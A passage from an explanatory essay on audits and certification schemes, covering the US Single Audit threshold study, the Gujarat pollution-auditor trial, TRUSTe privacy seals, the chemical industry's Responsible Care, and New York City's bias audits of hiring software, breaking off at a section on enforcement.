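The tax office bears the loss, and it could inspect companies that have no auditor. The Norwegian inspections suggest that this would be an inefficient way to find large amounts of unpaid tax. Making sure that a competent accountant prepares droppers' tax returns would address the errors in them more directly.

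Some companies don't need lenders to trust them. The Economic Crime Authority examined 325 reports of suspected crime in Swedish companies from two months of 2015, and judged that 45 percent of the companies had been used as tools for crime. Riksrevisionen reports that companies without an auditor were much more likely to have been set up for that purpose. The reports covered only companies already under suspicion, so they are weak evidence about the average company that dropped its auditor. But a company that exists to launder money may never apply for a loan, in which case a higher interest rate for unaudited borrowers would not deter its owners.

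## When the audited party picks and pays the auditor: US federal grants and factories in Gujarat

When an exemption lets a company drop its audit, its auditor loses a fee. If clients choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who has just lost a few clients has more reason to please the rest. A change to the rules for US federal grants let researchers look for this effect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, other researchers stopped polluting factories from choosing their auditors and sent independent teams to re-measure the pollution.

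### An exemption for small grant recipients

The US government gives about $900 billion a year in grants to some 22,000 organisations, including universities, hospitals, charities and local governments. An organisation that spends more than a set amount of this money in a year must have a Single Audit, which covers all its federal grants. The recipient invites bids from private auditors, picks one and pays the fee out of its grants. The auditor gives one opinion on the recipient's accounts and another on whether it followed the rules attached to the money. If the recipient doesn't fix the problems the auditor reports, the government can withhold payments or bar it from future grants.

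In 2015 the Single Audit threshold rose from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about 10 percent of recipients. In *Contagious Deregulation*, Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu (2024) found that almost none of these kept the audit voluntarily. Between 2010 and 2015, 11,102 organisations below the new threshold had filed Single Audits, but from 2016 the number was close to zero. In Britain, by contrast, two-thirds of newly exempt companies were still audited in the first year. A British company could hope for a cheaper loan by keeping its audit, while a charity probably had little to gain from a Single Audit that the government no longer required. Because nearly all the exempt recipients dropped the audit, outsiders could learn little about a recipient from its decision to do so.

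The researchers were more interested in the recipients that still had to be audited. Suppose an auditor has two grant clients, a small charity and a large one, and the reform lets the small charity leave. The auditor would now lose all its grant work if the large charity left too, and other auditors that have lost clients would be glad to take over. If the large charity has misused part of its grant, the auditor may overlook the misuse, or may have cut its fee to keep the client and done too little work to notice.

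The reform could also have led auditors to compete by working harder, which would have produced more negative opinions. Or it could have made recipients more careful, because the government had fewer reports to read and could study each one more closely.

Hajda and colleagues compared two groups of auditors from 2013 to 2018. The exposed auditors had at least one client that spent less than $750,000 in 2015. The others had no client that small but had at least one that spent between $1 million and $1.5 million. A negative opinion here means a qualified or adverse one.

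| Type of opinion | Share of audits in 2015 | Effect of the reform | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any negative opinion | 7.2% | −3.0 points | −41% |
| Qualified | 5.2% | −1.5 points | −28% |
| Adverse | 1.95% | −1.6 points | −84% |

Among every 1,000 clients of exposed auditors, about 30 that would otherwise have received a negative opinion did not. Adverse opinions almost disappeared.

The estimated fall in negative opinions was about three points, but only about two when the comparison is limited to clients in the same state or to clients of the same kind. Over the longest period tested, the estimate was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. The effect may have faded as auditors left the market or found other work, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that.

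Better behaviour by clients is unlikely to explain the fall in negative opinions. Hajda and colleagues repeated the test using only clients that spent more than $750,000 both before and after the reform. The rules for these clients had not changed, yet negative opinions among them fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 6.1 percent. Their only difference from the comparison group was that their auditor also had a smaller client that the reform exempted from mandatory audits. If the government had started to read reports more closely, it would presumably have done so for both groups, so this would not explain the difference between them.

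### What a negative opinion costs the auditor

Exposed auditors lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average and struggled to replace them. Auditors also risked losing a client when they gave it a negative opinion. Such a client was 17.1 percent more likely to disappear from the records the next year, usually because it no longer had a large federal grant. If it stayed, it was 11.2 percent more likely to have changed auditor. These increases are small in absolute terms; for example, the chance of changing auditor rose from about 23 to 25 percent.

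That may understate what auditors had to fear. The figures cover only the negative opinions that auditors gave, and an auditor who expected to lose a client over one would have been the least likely to give it. On the other hand, a badly run organisation may lose its grant or fall out with its auditor whatever opinion the auditor gives.

Other figures make the pressure on auditors look weaker. The number of recipients fell by 17.9 percent after the reform and the number of auditors by 18.1 percent, so the national ratio of auditors to clients barely changed. The evidence of stiffer competition is that this ratio ended up higher in states where more auditors were exposed. Exposed auditors also went on to audit a larger total value of grants, even with fewer clients. They may have depended more on each remaining client, but it isn't clear that they were short of work.

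Hajda and colleagues then built a model of the auditor's decision, in which a negative opinion has the following cost:

cost = recurring cost + (switching cost − discount for large auditors)

The recurring cost applies to every negative opinion and includes the extra work and the risk of losing the client. The part in brackets applies only if the client's last opinion was positive. It reflects how rarely auditors switch from a positive opinion to a negative one. Only 2.6 percent of clients with a positive opinion received a negative one the next year, compared with 64 percent of those whose last opinion was negative.

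The estimated recurring cost almost tripled after the reform. The estimated switching cost fell by about a third, but large auditors lost most of their discount. Together, these changes lower the model's predicted share of negative opinions from 7.1 to 3.3 percent, close to the decline in the data.

The discount is related to Linda DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with many clients has less to lose by offending one of them. The records give this argument only modest support. Larger auditors followed a positive opinion with a negative one 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for smaller auditors.

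If auditors faced no recurring cost, the model predicts that the share of negative opinions would rise from 8.2 to 19.1 percent. About $21 billion more in grants each year would come with a negative opinion. The researchers compare this to using government auditors, who would not fear losing a client. But a government auditor would still have to gather the evidence for a negative opinion, and the recurring cost includes that effort, so independence alone would probably raise the share by less. No one separately checked how recipients had used their money, so the study can't establish how many of the extra negative opinions would be deserved.

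Hajda and colleagues also suggest cheaper remedies, such as subsidising the overtime that a thorough audit requires, or insuring auditors against losing a client after a negative opinion. The threshold has risen again, to $1 million for financial years starting on or after 1 October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*.

A government that exempts small organisations may therefore also weaken the audits of large ones. Estimates of an exemption's costs usually leave this out. In Norway, audit prices stopped rising for companies that kept their auditors, and Langli counted this as a saving. But if auditors competed for those companies by checking less as well as by charging less, part of that saving came from weaker audits, which harmed the people who relied on the accounts.

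The result also affects how to interpret the British credit scores. A large US grant recipient could change auditors but still had to have one, while British companies that kept their auditors were free to drop them, so British auditors had at least as much reason to become lenient. Lenders who understood this would have trusted these companies' accounts less than before, so any rise in their credit scores would be stronger evidence that choosing to keep an auditor counted in their favour.

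### Cheap audits for unwilling clients

In the European Union, a wider audit mandate attracted new auditors who offered cheaper audits. One might have expected the extra business to make auditors stricter, if the risk of losing clients makes them lenient. EU law has required limited companies to have their accounts audited since the 1980s, but each country may exempt smaller private companies and sets its own size limits. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) used these differences to study how mandates affect the audit industry.

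In Germany, coming under the mandate raised a company's chance of having an audit by 63 percentage points, so most companies near the threshold would not have bought one otherwise. Among audited companies, those just above the threshold, which were required to have an audit, were much less likely to use a Big Four firm than those just below it, which had volunteered. Similarly, British companies that later dropped the audit had paid lower fees while it was compulsory than companies that kept it.

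Breuer, Le and Vetter estimate what happens when a country extends its mandate to another 10 percent of companies:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of audit firms in the country | +7% |
| Concentration of the audit market | −9% |
| Number of clients of a given audit firm | +2.5% |
| Average size of its clients | −5.8% |
| Number of its employees | +3% |
| Its total staff costs | +2.3% |

Staff numbers rise faster than staff costs, so the cost per employee falls by about 0.7 percent. German employment records also show more auditors and lower average pay. Normally an industry that needs more workers has to pay them more. The researchers argue that average pay falls here because much of the new demand is for basic audits, which smaller firms carry out with less experienced staff.

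Clients choose their own auditors, which could explain both this result and the American one. A company that wants only to satisfy the law has no reason to pay for a demanding auditor, and a mandate brings many such companies into the market. An exemption lets them leave, but auditors may then have to compete harder for the remaining clients.

Breuer and colleagues found that audit mandates had no significant benefits for companies or the people who deal with them, including in productivity and tax collection. The clearest beneficiary was the audit industry. The researchers think low-quality audits may explain the lack of benefits. But the size of an audit firm is a rough measure of quality, and a small local firm may be able to check a small company's books well. Measuring quality directly requires someone to repeat the auditor's work, as happened in Gujarat.

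### Factories that bought their own pollution readings

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The court did foresee conflicts of interest. The board recertifies each audit team every two years, a team may audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a factory must change its auditor after three years. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate, and a factory that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

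Even so, few people trusted the results. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mainly as a formality. Industry sued to end the audits, arguing that the board didn't act on them, but lost. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

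In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned about half the factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Usual arrangement | Reform |
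|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; 35,000 to 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements of 20% of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, which the researchers call backchecks. The staff arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the factory. In 2010 the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

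Near the end of the trial, the colleges also visited factories under the usual arrangement. Auditors had reported 93 percent of those factories as within the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Auditors had put 73 percent in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. An auditor can write down a figure in that band without measuring anything, and the factory passes without looking suspiciously good.

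The reform removed most of this false reporting. The study's estimates imply the following shares for all pollutants together.

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reform | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The gap, which measures how often auditors falsely cleared a reading, fell by about 80 percent. The same figures give a rough estimate of d, the probability in the earlier model that an audit exposes a violation. Under the usual arrangement, 44.3 percent of readings were over the limit and auditors reported 15.5 percent as over, so they exposed at most 35 percent of violations. Under the reform, they exposed up to 86 percent.

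This difference would matter even if the audits were voluntary. Suppose Gujarat inspected only the factories that had no clean audit report. Avoiding an inspection could be worth far more than 24,000 rupees to a badly polluting factory, so it would buy an audit that was likely to miss its violations. Both clean and dirty factories would then volunteer, so the board could learn little from a factory's choice to be audited.

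Auditors had volunteered to work under the reform, so it might have attracted the more honest ones. But some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were more truthful under the reform, when the factory could neither choose nor pay them, and were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit.

### Cleaner factories

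The colleges and other survey teams measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. By then, factories under the reform were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

Part of the average difference comes from a few factories under the usual arrangement with extremely high readings. When the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect falls to 0.11 standard deviations. They prefer the larger, uncapped figure because those factories had violated the rules before and also had high readings for other pollutants. Under either calculation, pollution fell mostly among the dirtiest fifth of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points,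 which could easily be chance.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including new pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They call these numbers tentative, since the cost figure leaves out the expense of running the equipment and the benefit figure relies on estimates of harm that may not fit Gujarat. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

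### Which parts of the reform mattered

The legal requirement to be audited cannot explain the improvement, because it applied to both groups. The factories under the reform were also no more likely than the others to file a report, and about 70 percent did so each year. Limits on how long an auditor may serve and the threat of losing a certificate applied to both groups too. US reforms after Enron's collapse restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, but companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

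The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't measure what each contributed. They argue that each rule would have been weak without the others. With only a higher fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or returned some of it to the factory. With only backchecks, they would still have competed to be known as lenient. Random assignment would have failed on its own if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

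Some separate evidence supports two parts of the reform. Reported pollution had been falling during 2009 at the factories under the reform, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. There was no similar jump at the other factories. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at factories under the usual arrangement, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too.

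A voluntary audit could still signal quality if auditors were paid from a central fund. A firm could choose whether to be audited, and an outside body could then assign the auditor and check a sample of its work. Outsiders would still see which firms had volunteered, and could draw a firmer conclusion from that because a bad firm would find it harder to pass. But a firm could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, or signal quality by hiring a strict one.

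In the Gujarat trial, honest reports also had to lead to penalties before factories would clean up. The board's records show that when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when the reading was above the limit but less than one and a half times it. Factories only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, and their pollution hardly changed.

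## When worse firms seek the label: web privacy seals and the chemical industry's Responsible Care

In Gujarat, the law required audits of clean and dirty factories alike. When a scheme is voluntary and its checks are lenient, the worst firms may be the most eager to join, which economists call adverse selection. Researchers have found it in two American schemes, one that sold privacy seals to websites and another in which chemical companies promised to pollute less.

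### What a privacy seal revealed about a website

In the late 1990s, companies such as TRUSTe and BBBOnline began to certify websites. A site could display a seal if it accepted their privacy rules and paid a yearly fee, which could reach $7,999 at TRUSTe. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to regulation.

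TRUSTe did little checking, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman 2009). At first, a site only needed a privacy policy. Some later rules repeated what the law or credit card companies already required. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments, and it withdrew two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from users after January 2003 and decided that none of them required a site to change anything.

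Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. Its software visited websites, entered a new email address in every form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware, which tracks people without their knowledge. He applied the results to about half a million of the most visited sites.

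| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were safe, but visitors had reason to trust them slightly less than sites without it. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. The journal version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same main result.

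TRUSTe's customers may have failed SiteAdvisor's tests more often only because they ran complicated sites, which can fail in more ways than simple ones. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email forms. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. His coefficients imply that, among these sites, one with the seal was about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it, down from more than twice as likely in the original comparison.

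BBBOnline evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about businesses, and to have a satisfactory record there. Three of its sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about seven if they had been like the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, and among complicated sites the estimated difference was in the opposite direction, though also not statistically significant. The figures are too small to establish that the stricter seal identified better sites.

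TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. The objection about privacy is fair, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman was testing whether sites matched what visitors probably took the seal to mean, not whether they followed those rules. But if SiteAdvisor was too harsh, it should have been harsh on sites without the seal too, so its harshness would not explain a difference between the two groups.

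The FTC later accused TRUSTe of failing more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to recertify companies every year as it had promised, and of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit organisation (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

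### Which chemical companies belonged to Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

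Members of Responsible Care agreed to follow more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no limits on emissions. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. At first, the programme did not require a third-party audit of these reports.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. For each of 3,606 plants, they predicted emissions from the number of employees and the plant's narrow branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its kind.

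Members' plants were dirtier than other companies' plants, even after allowing for size and branch of the industry. The study's correlations imply a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Members were also larger, and they worked in branches that were dirtier by nearly one standard deviation. Comparing total emissions would therefore have exaggerated how badly members ran their plants.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Members may have reported their emissions more fully. They may also have produced more per employee, which would make their plants look dirty for their size.

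Most of the 130 members in 1990 had probably joined the trade association for its lobbying and other services, before Responsible Care existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew the programme came with membership, so they are a better test of who wanted the label. They too were dirtier than non-members, but the relationship between pollution and membership was only about half as strong.

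### Did members clean up faster?

A dirty company might join to learn how to pollute less. Its poor record would then be a reason for joining, and outsiders could expect the company to improve.

King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care helped its members improve. After 1990, non-members' average yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about two. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but this second difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox followed each company over time, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left. The evidence that the program slowed its members down is therefore weak.

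Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Responsible Care members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. The programme may not be the cause of this difference, because dirty plants often have more easy improvements to make and companies chose whether to belong.

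To account for companies choosing whether to join, the researchers predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow keener to join, but it shouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. This method fails if a company applies what it learns at one plant to the others.

On this basis, members' plants did not cut pollution more than comparable plants did. In several tests, membership raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress. The results also suggest that companies that struggled to reduce pollution were the most likely to join.

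### Why a bad record makes a label worth more

A label may be worth more to a bad firm than to a good one, because the good firm already has some of the trust that the label provides. If the check is weak, the bad firm can also expect to pass.

Suppose a privacy seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known shop would gain only $4,000 in extra sales from it, because most visitors trust the shop anyway, so it doesn't buy the seal. A site that secretly sells email addresses would gain $12,000. If the certifier catches one such site in five, and being caught carries no further penalty, the dishonest site's expected gain is still $9,600, so it buys the seal. This is the reverse of the separation described earlier, in which only good firms find an audit worth buying.

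The certifier would have to catch more than 58 percent of dishonest sites to deter them. Even then, the shop would not buy the seal unless it became cheaper or more valuable. A strict certifier can therefore end up with few customers. BBBOnline reported only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed its privacy scheme to new applicants. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes the same tension in voluntary environmental programmes, which have to attract members while upholding standards.

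A dishonest site gains from the seal only if visitors mistake it for a sign of honesty. If all visitors knew which sites bought the seal, it would put them off and no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors never learn this and that others learn slowly, judging a seal by the sites that had it in the past.

TRUSTe's history is consistent with slow learning. In January 1998 it had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2000 it had 1,467, of which 1.8 percent were untrustworthy, and by January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4 percent were. Unlike the figures in the table, these include less popular sites. Edelman had no old test results, so he judged earlier members by how they behaved later, and the true early figures could differ.

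Responsible Care could attract dirty companies without misleading anyone. King and Lenox point out that a company sued after an accident could cite its membership to argue that it had followed the industry's normal practice and had not been negligent. That protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to have an accident, and it remains valuable even if every neighbour of the plant knows that members pollute more.

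### What the power to expel members adds

A trade association has limited power to punish a bad member, and its main threat is expulsion. Competition law restricts the penalties that rival companies can agree to impose on one another, and a member under pressure can leave and stop paying fees.

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined this problem in a 2003 article, *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, by comparing four trade associations' programmes. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) draws on this and related work to argue that a programme without explicit penalties is likely to attract poor performers and give them little reason to improve.

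Programmes differed widely in how they treated members who fell short. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes the position around 2000.

| Programme | Outside check | Pressure on poor performers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Optional; about half of members had one | Ranking shown to other members; no expulsions |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Compulsory every three years | Expulsion |
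| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | Optional; about 36 companies chose it | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | None | Peer pressure |

The distributors' association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a review of their written policies. After it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Some of these companies may have had something to hide, and others may have objected to the cost. Either way, the audit requirement changed the association's membership before auditors had reported on those companies.

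By April 2000 auditors had visited more than 120 distributors and told only three to correct their systems and pay for another visit. Either most of the remaining members were sound or the audit was easy to pass. The auditors confirmed that a company had the required procedures, but not that the procedures worked.

Chemical makers that sold through these distributors wanted to know more, so a group of 18 paid for a further inspection, which covered, for instance, how workers actually unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks. This avoids the main weakness of having the audited company pay, because the companies that rely on the report pay for it. They can also stop selling through a distributor that does badly, which is a stronger penalty than expulsion from a trade association.

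About a third of the textile association's members joined its voluntary environmental programme. Many of them supplied clothing brands that had their own codes of conduct, so joining may mainly have shown who a company's customers were rather than its environmental quality.

### Third-party certification after 2002

Responsible Care became stricter in 2002, when it replaced its old codes with a new management system and added compulsory security rules with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also date the start of third-party certification to that year.

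The emissions data in the two main studies end in 1996 and 2001, so neither can show what certification achieved. If certification worked as a screen, dirty companies should have left or cleaned up, and new members should have been cleaner than those that joined in the 1990s. Researchers could test this with the same EPA data. Whether certification worked would depend largely on what the certifiers examined. In the optional reviews of the 1990s, reviewers checked that a company had a documented plan, and a heavily polluting plant could pass with good paperwork.

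King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business essay *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. He also wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care improve.

### How to tell which way a label points

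Outsiders can rarely test a scheme's members themselves, as Edelman or King and Lenox did, but they can find out how its certifiers check for violations. Certifiers who visit unannounced and measure outcomes such as emissions or spam will catch more bad firms than those who read a questionnaire. When TRUSTe's members broke the rules, the proof came from outsiders' complaints, not TRUSTe's own checks.

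The number of expulsions is also informative, but only alongside the number of violations that came to light. A scheme with no expulsions might have excellent members, but that is a less plausible explanation for TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years, given the thousands of complaints it received. A label is probably more reliable if its scheme has expelled members, even though the expulsions may make the scheme look worse in the news.

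Expulsion matters more when outsiders learn about it. The chemical distributors' association said it had expelled companies but would not name them, so customers couldn't tell whether a non-member distributor had failed, resigned or never applied.

The American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, went further by twice giving its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite researchers who credit the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

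It also helps to know whether a certifier accepts responsibility for its mistakes. TRUSTe's terms told visitors not to rely on its certificates, although third-party audits are meant to be relied on. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligence and having regulators require them to publish the complaints they receive.

If a scheme rarely detects violations, expels nobody and publishes no failures, outsiders have no reason to think better of its members. Membership in such a scheme is a mild warning if the firms with the worst records also have the most to gain from joining. That possibility is worth checking for any voluntary commitment, including those made by AI developers. If the scheme catches most violators and names them, bad firms have reason not to join, so membership is a good sign.

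## Compulsory audits of algorithms: New York City hiring tools and large platforms in the EU

Firms that dislike scrutiny can stay out of a voluntary audit scheme, but a mandate is supposed to bring them in. Two mandates for audits of algorithms have run long enough to test this. New York City requires yearly bias audits of software that employers use to screen job applicants, but each employer judges whether the law applies to it. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and a regulator decides which services are covered.

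### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to the department's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. This duty falls on the employer, not the software vendor.

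The auditor's main task is to compare how often the software selects people from different groups:

selection rate = applicants selected from a group / applicants from that group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 54 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.36, so the impact ratio for women is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

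Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.72 must publish a summary of the results on its website but may keep using the software, unless another law against discrimination forbids it.

The city doesn't approve auditors. Anyone impartial may do an audit if they had no part in developing, distributing or using the software and have no significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The client still picks and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform.

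### Few audits, and no way to count breaches

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

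These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives to its software's output. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So an employer that gives more weight to interviews might not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

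An employer may also have no posted audit because it uses no such software or because it keeps its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, so the mandate changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

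When employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a mandate works partly like a voluntary scheme. But outsiders can't fairly assume the worst of an employer that posts no audit results, because many employers have nothing to audit, and an employer that withholds a bad result can be mistaken for one of them.

Such an employer has good reason not to publish its audit, because a low ratio could give evidence to rejected applicants or to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The city's fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. The researchers also knew of one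 employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though that employer may have stopped using the software.

Selective publication can make software on the market look much fairer than it is. Suppose 100 employers use covered software, and half have audits with a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results post their audits but only five of the others do, 91 percent of the published audits will have no ratio below 0.8. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet the interviewed auditors said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below that level. The researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from employers withholding bad results.

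Some companies published audits without having to. Five of the 19 audit reports found in an early search came from software vendors, which the law doesn't cover. One employer posted an audit along with a long statement that its software fell outside the law. A vendor can use a clean audit to reassure customers, so these audits could in principle signal better software, but only if biased software would have failed them.

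### What the audits missed

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier result than it seems to, because a full audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations), so many audits can have at least one low ratio even if few ratios are low. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

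In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose that 50 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 54/200 to 104/200, depending on how many of the 50 were selected. With the men's rate still at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.04. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case because it puts all the missing applicants in one group. When the researchers instead assumed that they were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure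 fell to 28 percent. Auditors can't supply the missing data themselves because the city doesn't let them infer an applicant's race or sex.

An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same software, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Sixteen percent of reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could have detected bias in the software.

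An audit that follows the rules can still miss bias. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and nearly all of them are men, the audit won't detect the disparity.

The law also doesn't specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Most employers lease their software, so usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's model or the data used to train it.

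### Enforcement in New York

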